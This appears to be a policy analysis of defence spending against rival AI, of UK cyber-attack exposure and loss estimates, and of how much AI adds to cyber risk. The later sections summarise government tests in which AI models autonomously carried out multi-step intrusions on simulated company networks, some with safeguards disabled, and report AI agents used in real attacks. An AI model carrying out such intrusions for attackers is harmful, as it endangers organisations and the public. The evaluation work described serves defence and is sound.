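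Spending on defence against a rival's AI should depend on what the rival can do and how much it costs to stop it. If a rival buys £1 billion of AI-guided drones and £200 million of jammers and nets would stop most of them, it is sensible to spend £200 million. If each interceptor costs more than the drone it destroys, the state may need to spend more than £1 billion or use a different kind of defence. Neither case gives a reason to spend the same sum as the rival on the same kind of weapon. Equipment that can only defend also worsens the security dilemma less than equipment that could support an attack.

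The more AI systems a state deploys, the more accidents it should expect from them. Suppose an army has 1,000 AI systems and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. It should expect 10 failures a year. If it doubles the number of systems to match a rival, and hurried testing doubles the failure rate, it should expect 40. The testing budget should therefore grow with the number of systems in use and how often they change. Jensen and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to the exact versions they tested, so under the American 30-day rule, testers would have to repeat such work within weeks of each new release. A programme that raised spending on purchases but not on testing would make accidents more likely.

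Escalation depends on how the two sides interact, so neither can remove the risk by buying more AI. In 86% of Payne's games, at least one random accident replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's choice of a lower level of nuclear escalation into all-out nuclear war. Real governments can telephone each other, so reliable crisis communication is a cheap and valuable safeguard.

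Agreements can address part of the risk of escalation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Those statements do not cover the reports and options that AI may prepare for the humans in control. An agreement that covered this advice would mostly need rules about which AI systems may advise whom, and inspectors to check compliance. It could cost more than the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for reducing nuclear risk, because the inspectors would need methods that do not exist yet. Research on those methods is one of the few ways money could directly reduce the risk of escalation.

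Spending from one of the three budgets can also undermine the aims of another. Faster targeting may reduce the danger from an enemy's AI while leaving commanders less time to notice an error or a false alarm. A ministry that counts only the first effect will overestimate how much safer its spending has made the state.

### Pooling money with allies

Small states cannot match the United States or China, so the matching rule is of little use to them, but they can share costs. Most of the cost of software is in developing it, and extra copies cost little. Suppose ten countries each have £100 million for a system that detects hostile drones, which costs £600 million to develop and £20 million to install in each country. None could afford it alone, but together they could develop it, install it in all ten and have £200 million left for testing.

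NATO already has two bodies for this work, the NATO Innovation Fund and DIANA, an accelerator for new defence technology. Bego identifies fragmented national efforts as a major obstacle for the EU's technology and defence industries. Venture capital investment in European companies whose AI has both civilian and military uses rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025, but from a low base. American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of all European NATO countries combined.

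Public funding for shared development still falls short of the need. EUISS's *When stars align* (2025), from the EU's security research institute, finds that European spending on defence research lags behind spending on equipment. Countries that buy finished weapons separately pay the development costs of several competing products, or send the money to foreign suppliers. These figures measure spending and do not show that joint programmes have made any member safer.

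Pooling also has drawbacks. Each member has a reason to contribute little and use what the others pay for. A joint programme can be slow to agree on requirements, and a member that depends on shared software may lose access in a political dispute. Many governments are building national AI systems instead because they fear such dependence. Bego warns that these systems could become incompatible. Allies whose systems cannot exchange data would then pay more and cooperate less well in a war.

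A small country can also specialise. Bego cites an index that ranks Israel's AI industry seventh, although the country is 29th by GDP and 97th by population. Israel's companies draw on battlefield experience and employ veterans of its armed forces, and Ukraine's drone makers learn from the current war, so a country at peace cannot simply copy them. But it could specialise in work that allies need and that provokes nobody, such as testing. If ten countries use the same model, one well-funded laboratory can test it for all of them, in all their languages, and send the results to each ministry before its forces receive the software.

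## How exposed are large firms and governments to cyber attack?

A government can inspect its own computer systems and ask companies at home about the attacks they have suffered, though it cannot fully inspect a rival's armed forces. Britain surveys businesses to count attacks and audits government systems for weaknesses. Several studies also estimate what attacks cost.

### What businesses report

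The most quoted figures come from a yearly survey that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and found that 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Among large businesses (at least 250 employees), 69% did.

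A "breach or attack" includes attempts that a firm's defences stopped, so it need not have done any harm. By far the most common type is phishing, which here means that staff received a fraudulent email or landed on a fraudulent website. Among affected businesses, 51% reported only phishing. One large company said it blocks more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. A company like that will report a breach or attack every year, however good its defences are.

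| Reported in the past 12 months | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 69% |
| Phishing | 38% | 63% |
| Someone impersonating the firm or its staff | 12% | 47% |
| Viruses, spyware and similar software | 7% | 23% |
| Attacks that try to slow or take down a website or service | 3% | 9% |
| Ransomware | 1% | 7% |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 48% |

The last row uses a stricter definition. According to DSIT's technical report, cyber crime excludes attacks that software stopped, and includes phishing only if an employee engaged with the message or the sender targeted that particular organisation.

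Actual harm is rarer. Of the businesses that reported a breach or attack, 19% (about 8% of all businesses) suffered a listed outcome such as stolen money, damaged systems or lost access to files. DSIT found no difference by size in the share of affected firms that suffered harm, which would mean that about 13% of all large firms did.

Larger firms would report more attacks even if attackers targeted every employee equally. Suppose each employee has a 0.5% chance each year of noticing a phishing email and reporting it. A firm with ten employees then has a 5% chance of recording an attack, while a firm with 500 has a 92% chance. Large firms also tend to have better monitoring, and DSIT suggests small firms may miss more attacks. The higher figure for large firms is therefore weak evidence that they are easier to break into. The gap in ransomware is better evidence, because a firm is very unlikely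 to miss an attack that locks its files.

The share of businesses reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1% in a year, but this is weak evidence about large firms because 81% of businesses are micro businesses, with fewer than ten employees. The share of micro businesses reporting ransomware also fell significantly, from 3% to 1% over two years. The 7% for large firms represents about 11 of the 155 that took part, so the true share could be between about 3% and 11%.

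The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) called the statistics clear and insightful, but found DSIT's information on confidence intervals and sampling too complex for users to understand fully. It recommended that DSIT state the margin of error plainly. For the headline figure on large firms, the margin is about 8 points either way, so 69% means somewhere between 61% and 77%. The review was published in March, only a month before the survey results, and DSIT will consider most of the recommendations for next year's edition.

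The survey is weakest on the attacks that matter most for exposure. Firms can report only attacks they have detected, and DSIT acknowledges that badly hit firms may be less willing to take part, although it has no direct evidence of this. DSIT ran a separate survey of larger organisations until 2025, partly to fill this gap. The main survey also excludes public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities.

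### What auditors found in government systems

For central government, the best evidence comes from GovAssure, a programme that began in April 2023. Before then, departments rated their own security, and officials estimated from those ratings that 25% of government organisations met the minimum standards. Under GovAssure, a department first identifies the systems that its most important services rely on. It then agrees a security target with the centre of government, based on its role, how likely attackers are to choose it and how much risk it will accept. The department scores itself against an NCSC framework, independent reviewers check the scores, and the two sides agree a plan to fix the most urgent problems.

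The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reported the results of the first year. Thirty-five departments and other public bodies assessed 72 critical systems, and reviewers checked 58 of them. They found several basic controls at a low level of maturity, including:

- asset management, which means knowing what equipment and software an organisation has
- protective monitoring, which means watching for intruders
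- response planning

Officials told ministers that the risk to government was extremely high. These findings are stronger evidence than survey answers because someone other than the owner examined each system. But departments chose the 58 systems for their importance, so the findings don't show what share of all government systems is weak. They also don't show how likely a successful attack is, although weak controls make one more likely.

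GovAssure left out legacy systems because many of its recommended controls would not apply to them, so the oldest equipment got the least detailed examination. In March 2024 departments reported at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 red, meaning serious problems were likely and would do a lot of damage. The National Audit Office concluded that the government did not know how vulnerable these systems were to cyber attack, or how well departments had isolated them from the rest of their networks.

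By January 2025 the count had risen to 319 legacy systems in 28 organisations, with about a quarter rated red, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The 40% increase in ten months probably reflects fuller reporting more than ageing equipment. In January 2026 the UK government estimated that 28% of its whole technology estate was legacy. This figure is separate from the 28% of the earlier 228 legacy systems that departments had rated red.

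Nobody can say how much of its legacy technology the government has replaced. A minister said in a written parliamentary answer that DSIT had suspended reporting on legacy systems in 2025 because it burdened departments (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The existing data also omits the Ministry of Defence and organisations that never replied, according to a summary of an official letter (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026). The scores measure how outdated a system is, not how much depends on it, so a red rating alone does not establish high exposure. New measurements have been postponed to autumn 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a later letter.

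A senior official told the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee (2026) in April that GovAssure had found widespread weakness in the same basic controls in its first two years. DSIT had begun the third year by December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2025). From 2026/27, only companies that meet an NCSC standard may carry out the independent reviews, according to UK Government Security's *GovAssure newsletters*. This should make the results more consistent.

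Australian audits point to similar problems and show how much the measured share of legacy technology depends on what auditors count. The *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) by the Auditor-General of South Australia found that 16% of the state government's databases, 24% of its applications and 49% of its hardware devices were legacy technology. The share across all items was 41%, mainly because there are so many devices. A country that counts devices could therefore look two or three times as exposed as one that counts databases. The Queensland Audit Office, which tracks flaws in the controls on public bodies' computer systems, found 13 significant deficiencies and 198 lesser ones in 2025. That was fewer than a year before, but public bodies had still not fixed almost half of the flaws from earlier years.

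The NCSC managed 430 potentially severe incidents between September 2023 and August 2024 and classed 89 as nationally significant. In 2020–21, about 40% of the incidents it managed were aimed at the public sector. These counts capture serious attacks better than the business survey does, but they don't measure cost.

### Who paid for the largest attacks

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 shows that a cyber attack on one large firm can harm the wider economy. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* attributes the estimated £1.9 billion loss to the company, whereas SC Media reported the same sum as the cost to the British economy. SC Media's account is more likely to be correct, and it means that other businesses, such as suppliers, bore part of the loss. The attack also put thousands of jobs at risk, and the Bank of England judged that it contributed to slower economic growth.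 The government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, but that sum should not be added to the £1.9 billion, because taxpayers pay only if the borrower fails to repay.

The cost of an attack on a public body can grow for years. Criminals attacked the British Library with ransomware in October 2023, stole its data and published about 500,000 records. By March 2024 the library had reported £600,000 in additional costs directly attributable to the attack. A year later an official told the Public Accounts Committee that the library estimated the cost of its response at £6 million to £7 million, about ten times the earlier figure and more than 40% of its reserves. Neither figure includes the value of the research that readers could not do while the library's services were down.

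Sometimes the main loss from an attack is disrupted services rather than money. In June 2024 attackers hit Synnovis, a company that provides blood tests and other pathology services to the NHS in south-east London. Two hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The hospitals were exposed through a supplier, a weakness that an audit of their own computers could easily have missed. Large companies face the same problem, and only 48% review the cyber risks of their immediate suppliers. The *2026 Statement on the Government Cyber Action Plan* (Murray, 2026), by the minister for digital government, describes an attack on the Legal Aid Agency that also harmed the public, compromising personal data and disrupting the processing of legal aid applications.

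When many organisations depend on one supplier, its mistake can cost as much as a cyber attack. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted thousands of British services in 2024. The UK government estimates that this cost the economy £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion, about the same as the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. Backup systems and tested recovery plans would help with both faulty updates and attacks, but better defences against hackers would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage.

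KPMG modelled a cyber attack that disrupts the railways for a week and put the cost at £1.8 billion, according to Wired-Gov's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy*. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, would lose £123 million. Delays would cost passengers £281 million, and the rest of the economy would lose up to £1.4 billion. The harm to others would therefore be almost 14 times Network Rail's own loss. Once that harm exceeds 172% of an operator's own loss, the best level of spending on protection for society can be more than everything the operator itself expects to lose. An operator's own accounts can therefore be a poor measure of a country's exposure.

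### How KPMG arrived at £14.7 billion

The most widely used estimate of Britain's yearly losses is the £14.7 billion in the government's independent research. It comes from KPMG's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* (2025). (The same number appears in the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), but there it is the yearly revenue of the British cyber security industry. The match is a coincidence.)

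KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, multiplied the number of businesses that suffer a significant attack by an average cost. It took the number from the 2024 DSIT survey, counting only firms that suffered a harmful outcome and a cost of more than £500. The average cost came from Cyentia, a research company whose data covers mainly American incidents. The table shows this calculation for each size of firm.

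| Size of firm | Firms with a significant attack | Average cost used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 employees) | 70,242 | £152,766 | £10.7bn |
| Small (10–49) | 10,357 | £236,832 | £2.5bn |
| Medium (50–249) | 2,880 | £216,818 | £0.6bn |
| Large (250 or more) | 1,229 | £712,349 | £0.9bn |
| All | 84,708 | – | £14.7bn |

Almost three quarters of the national loss therefore falls on firms with fewer than ten employees, and only 6% on large firms. That split is hard to believe, because the £0.9 billion loss for all large firms is less than half the estimated cost of the attack on Jaguar Land Rover alone.

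The total for micro firms is probably much too high because the two sources cover different kinds of attack. The survey includes any harmful attack that cost more than £500, while the American data mostly covers incidents serious enough to become public. A small shop that lost £600 to a virus is therefore counted as losing £152,766. In the latest survey, the median cost for micro and small firms that suffered a harmful outcome was £560, and 95% of them put it at £14,440 or less. KPMG considers such answers too low, since many firms do not track their costs and a survey can easily miss the worst cases. Those objections are fair, but they would have to account for a very large gap between the survey answers and £152,766.

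If an attack cost micro and small firms £15,000 on average, the national total would fall from £14.7 billion to £2.7 billion. The £90 million that the government put into cyber resilience in 2026 would then have to prevent 6,000 attacks on small firms to pay for itself, instead of about 460.

KPMG's use of the geometric mean also pushes the estimate down. The geometric mean multiplies n costs together and takes the nth root, so a few enormous losses have little influence. Suppose nine attacks cost £10,000 each and a tenth costs £100 million. The geometric mean is about £25,000, which reasonably describes a typical attack. But multiplying it by ten gives a total of £250,000, when the real total is just over £100 million.

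KPMG's figures show that this effect is large. The geometric mean for financial firms is £309,181, but the costliest 5% of attacks on them cost at least £62 million each. Those attacks alone add at least £3.1 million to the ordinary average, ten times the figure KPMG used. The geometric mean therefore understates the cost of rare attacks on large firms. The American incidents overstate the cost of common attacks on small firms, but nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out. KPMG calls its total indicative and warns that it may be too high because the survey could overstate the number of significant attacks.

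The estimate also leaves out some kinds of harm. It covers only direct costs to the businesses attacked, so it would miss most of the losses in the railway scenario. KPMG's *Impact on consumers of cyber attacks* notes that researchers have not often considered consumers when assessing harm. techUK's *Government publishes independent study revealing cost of cyber attacks to UK economy* reports a separate estimate of £1 billion to £8.5 billion for the theft of intellectual property and other valuable knowledge in 2024.

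*The true cost of cyber attacks*, from the security software company ESET, puts the yearly cost to British businesses much higher, at £64 billion (£37.3 billion direct and £26.7 billion indirect). The biggest direct cost is the time staff spend dealing with attacks, and the biggest indirect cost is the rise in security budgets afterwards. Counting that rise as a loss makes the total unsuitable for deciding how much to spend, because every increase in spending makes the danger look larger and seems to justify another increase. ITPro's *Cyber attacks cost UK firms £64 billion each year* repeated the total and listed ransom payments and lost business among the other costs.

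### Why a few large losses decide the total

In 2011, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, described another problem with estimates that rely on surveys. A survey multiplies each answer to represent firms that did not take part, so one very large answer can determine the national total. Mistakes do not average out, because a firm can overstate its loss by millions but cannot report a loss below zero.

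The British survey shows how strong the effect would be. Its 155 large firms represent about 11,300, so each stands for roughly 73. If Jaguar Land Rover had taken part and reported a loss of £1.9 billion, scaling up its answer would have added £138 billion, or 4.6% of GDP, to the estimated national loss. A random sample of this size had about a 1.4% chance of including it, so most surveys would miss its loss and come out too low, while an occasional one would come out far too high. DSIT stopped publishing average costs in 2026 for this reason. It now reports the median, which is £0 for all businesses and £30 for medium and large ones.

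The median loss describes a typical firm's experience well, but it cannot measure tail risk. If most firms lost nothing, the median would be zero even if one firm's collapse damaged the whole economy.

Even a perfect record of past losses can be a poor guide to the risk of rare, very large attacks. Suppose an attack that costs £60 billion has a 2% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is £1.2 billion a year, but there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without such an attack, in which case the average recorded loss is zero. If it happens once in ten years, the average is £6 billion a year, five times the expected loss. A government that relied on the record would probably spend too little before the attack and too much after it. The probability can also change as systems become more connected and attackers get new tools, including AI.

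### A range for yearly losses

The table compares the estimates. It uses the same GDP of £3,000 billion as before, except for the theft of knowledge, where it uses the shares techUK reported for 2024.

| Estimate | Yearly loss | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG's method, with £15,000 per attack on micro and small firms | £2.7bn | 0.1% |
| KPMG's published total | £14.7bn | 0.5% |
| Theft of intellectual property and other knowledge | £1bn–£8.5bn | 0.04–0.30% |
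| ESET, direct costs only | £37.3bn | 1.2% |
| ESET, all costs | £64bn | 2.1% |

A reasonable range for losses from cyber attack in an ordinary year is 0.1% to 0.8% of GDP, or roughly £4 billion to £23 billion. The lower end adds the lowest estimate for stolen knowledge to the adjusted KPMG total. The upper end adds the highest estimate for stolen knowledge to KPMG's published total, and may count some thefts twice. The range leaves out ESET's total because it includes security budgets, and ESET's direct costs because they are scaled up from what businesses reported.

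An attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover would add about 0.06% of GDP to a year's losses, which matters a lot at the lower end of the range and very little at the upper end. The range excludes most of the harm to public services and consumers, and any catastrophe larger than those on record. Even so, it is wide enough to affect whether a programme is worth funding. Britain's £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre would pay for itself by preventing 0.6% of one year's losses at the upper end, but it would have to prevent 3.5% at the lower end.

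## How much of the cyber danger does AI add?

Britain's yearly cyber losses are estimated at £4 billion to £23 billion, but most of the data behind that estimate are from before autumn 2026, when the NCSC noticed a marked rise in attacks by people using AI. The estimate is therefore close to a baseline for losses without AI, although some attackers already used it. Scaling a budget to the danger from AI requires an estimate of the risk AI adds, which nobody has measured. Tests of AI models, official warnings and counts of attacks give only a rough idea of its size.

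### The comparison that would isolate AI's part

Ideally, researchers would compare a year's losses with those the same attackers would have caused on the same systems without AI. Nobody can observe the second amount, so researchers have to estimate it.

Counting all the damage from AI-assisted attacks overstates the danger AI adds, because criminals also use AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. Suppose 100 AI-assisted attacks cause £1 million of damage each, and the same criminals would have carried out 70 of them without AI. The total damage is £100 million, but AI adds only the £30 million from the other 30 attacks. If the 70 attacks would have done less damage without AI, say £900,000 each, AI adds a further £7 million, or £37 million in all.

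Several small effects can also combine into a large one. The expected loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and by the average damage. If AI raises each of these by 20%, the expected loss rises by 73%.

A comparison of attacks before and after AI tools spread needs a control, because reporting habits and international tensions change too. Suppose the hacking reports that a privacy regulator receives rise from 100 to 300 a month, while reports of lost laptops rise from 100 to 150. AI does not make people lose laptops, so organisations have probably become more willing to report incidents. That alone would have raised the hacking reports to 150. The remaining 150 reports are due to AI or to some other change in what attackers do.

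### What AI models can do in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two main types of cyber test. In a single task, a model has to solve one problem, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how it operates without seeing its source code. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without human help.

| Test | What the model faces | Results |
|---|---|---|
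| Apprentice-level tasks | Single problems for a beginner in the field | Just over 10% solved in early 2024, 50% in 2025 |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, starting from inside | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Another undefended network, also starting from inside | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
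| Zero Energy | A company network with stronger security and no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The single-task scores come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI published the results for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower in spring 2026, and it published the latest results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Anthropic makes Claude.

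AI models' cyber capabilities have grown faster than AISI expected. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is 5.9-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported AISI's warning that no single benchmark measures these capabilities precisely. The tests also limited how much text a model could process, and scores would have been higher without that limit.

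Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which suggests that it would break into this network at least 78% of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run used this one.

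The conditions also favoured the model. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reported more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on avoiding detection, up from 51%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A watchful defender might therefore have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded in Zero Energy.

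None of these scores compares attackers with AI to attackers without it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so the attack is possible without AI. A more direct test would give some skilled people an AI model and others only their usual tools, and compare how many networks each group broke into.

By lowering the cost of an attack, AI could increase the number of attacks on firms that were not worth attacking before. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 1% chance of earning a criminal £50,000, so its expected return is £500. The criminal would not pay an expert £2,000 to attempt it, but might pay £130, roughly the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

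### The claim about classified American systems

The most dramatic official claim came from Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, he said that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. The hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), was about innovation and affordability. Its four witnesses came from a technology trade association and three research organisations, so none could speak for the NSA or Anthropic.

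The NSA had used Mythos to probe its own networks in a controlled exercise, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, but many people online took Warner's remark to mean that an AI had hacked the agency. Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, who had quoted Warner, later said the quotation was accurate but had lost its context, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

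It is less clear whether the model broke in. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an anonymous American official confirmed that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. More than 100 security experts and executives who objected to government limits on Anthropic's models wrote that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

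Warner compared the AI's work with work that takes weeks. If human testers would have found the same flaws in three weeks, AI saved time but did nothing they couldn't have done. The time saved could still matter, because a team that tests one network every three weeks might test dozens in that time. But the public does not know how many systems the exercise covered, what access the model started with or how human testers had done on the same networks. An outside attacker would also have to reach those networks first. The claim is good evidence that highly protected systems contain flaws that AI can find quickly, but it gives no basis for estimating how much more likely a foreign attack has become.

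### The Five Eyes warning

Eleven days after the hearing, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). In it, six officials predicted that the most advanced models would transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They expected AI to make attacks easier and to shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

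The statement contains no probabilities or estimates of losses, so a finance ministry could not derive a budget from it. The officials advised reducing unnecessary access, installing updates faster, dealing with legacy systems, controlling who can log in and preparing for incidents. They called these actions "not new". Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, quoted the *Financial Times*' criticism that the statement left unclear what governments themselves were doing to make their countries safer.

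The NCSC made a more cautious forecast in 2025. It judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusions more effective by 2027 and lead to more frequent and intense threats. It also expected a growing divide between systems that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit the first part of that forecast.

### What officials have observed

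On 24 November the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used software that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency blamed the wide availability of such software, cheap open models, and illegal resellers of access to closed models. The agency found the agents fast, thorough and cheap to run, but easy to detect.

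The NCSC did not give the number of attacks, estimate their cost, or say how many of the attackers would have struck without AI. AI agents may make up a larger share of detected attacks than of all attacks, because they are easy to detect and skilled human intruders can stay hidden for longer.

Three weeks earlier, on 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported officials as saying that software makers were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation of those flaws. Some of the incidents behind the later report may have reached the NCSC late. Or criminals may have switched to AI without carrying out many more attacks in total, in which case AI had still added little risk.

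According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in spring. That is about 52 reports a day, nearly eight times the spring rate. At the spring rate, the regulator would have received at most 107 reports in 16 days, which leaves roughly 720 to explain.

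Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but it is impossible to tell how many from the count alone. One attack on a shared supplier can lead dozens of its customers to file reports, and organisations may report in October a breach that happened months before. Greater public concern can also lead organisations to look harder for intruders. Even if AI were behind all 720 extra reports, the count would be a poor measure of losses, because a report about a few customer records counts as much as one about millions.

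The FBI's warning of 5 December concerned critical infrastructure, a more dangerous target. AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting these sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Targeting includes failed attempts, and state-backed groups attacked such systems long before they had AI agents. The warning shows that attackers use AI against infrastructure, but not how much more often they succeed because of it.

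These counts imply very different financial losses. If AI raised British losses by 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the added loss would be £0.8 billion to £4.6 billion a year. The top of that range is almost six times the bottom because the baseline is so uncertain. If losses had risen as steeply as the Japanese reports, the added loss would be about £27 billion to £157 billion a year, or up to 5% of GDP. Nobody has reported damage on that scale, so the number of breach reports is a poor guide to losses.

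### Old weaknesses or new ones?

Officials and researchers disagree more about what AI helps attackers do than about whether it helps them. The NCSC's November report said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

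If this is right, AI adds real risk, but familiar remedies can reduce it. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real computer systems in several security tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means. The added risk also depends heavily on how much a firm has neglected its security. It might be small for a firm that has kept up with updates and access controls, but large for one that has relied on nobody noticing its mistakes.

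Even if good practice prevents "nearly all" of the attacks, as the NCSC found, most of the losses could remain. Suppose it prevents 95 of 100 attacks. If those 95 would have cost £10,000 each and the other five cost £1 million each, good practice prevents only about 16% of the losses. The NCSC has not published the cost data needed to check this.

Others put more weight on flaws that nobody knew about. The Next Web (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of these in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. An organisation cannot install an update for a flaw that its supplier has not discovered. Good security practice can still limit the damage, for example by isolating important systems, but it is less likely to keep the attacker out.

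The clearest case is in Anthropic and OpenAI's *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet data secret and proves who sent it. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

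The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, but that the agency saw no immediate threat. On 2 December the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

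This discovery limits how far the NCSC's November conclusion applies, because even a well-run company may have used the affected algorithms on expert advice. The discovery has not yet led to any known attack or loss. It would increase the risk from AI if attackers found the same weaknesses before organisations switched to other algorithms. If most organisations switch in time, AI will have removed a weakness that human mathematicians working for a hostile state might have found later.

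The NCSC changed its emphasis after the Zero Energy results. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, arguing that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations. This is compatible with its November report, published a week earlier, which described the attacks people were carrying out, often with cheap open models. The December report responded to what the strongest closed models can do without safeguards.

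### How AI helps defenders

AI-added risk can grow even while a country becomes safer. Suppose cyber attacks would cost £10 billion a year if nobody had AI, £9 billion if both sides had it and £6 billion if only defenders did. The AI-added risk is the £3 billion difference between the last two figures, although total losses are £1 billion lower than they would be without AI. A government that looked only at attackers' use of AI would miss this improvement.

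Defenders benefit most clearly when software makers find and fix flaws in their own products. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Each fix removes a flaw that attackers could have used, even though the high numbers may look like growing danger.

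How much the repairs help depends on how many flaws remain. If a program has 1,200 flaws that are equally easy to find and its maker fixes 1,000, a flaw that an attacker would have found has an 83% chance of being fixed already. If the program has 10,000 such flaws and the maker still fixes 1,000, the chance is only 10%. Nobody knows which example is closer to most real software.

The relative speed of attackers and software makers matters more than the speed of either. Suppose an attacker and a maker are equally likely to find a flaw first. If AI triples the speed of both, the attacker's chance of finding it first stays at 50%. If AI triples the attacker's speed but only doubles the maker's, that chance rises to 60%.

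After a flaw is found, the software's maker must repair it and users must install the update. Suppose a firm installs updates 30 days after their release. If attackers need 60 days to exploit a published flaw, the firm is safe from such attacks. If AI cuts that time to 10 days, the firm is exposed for the 20 days before it installs each update, even if the update fully repairs the flaw. A legacy system that no longer gets updates stays exposed until its owner isolates or replaces it.

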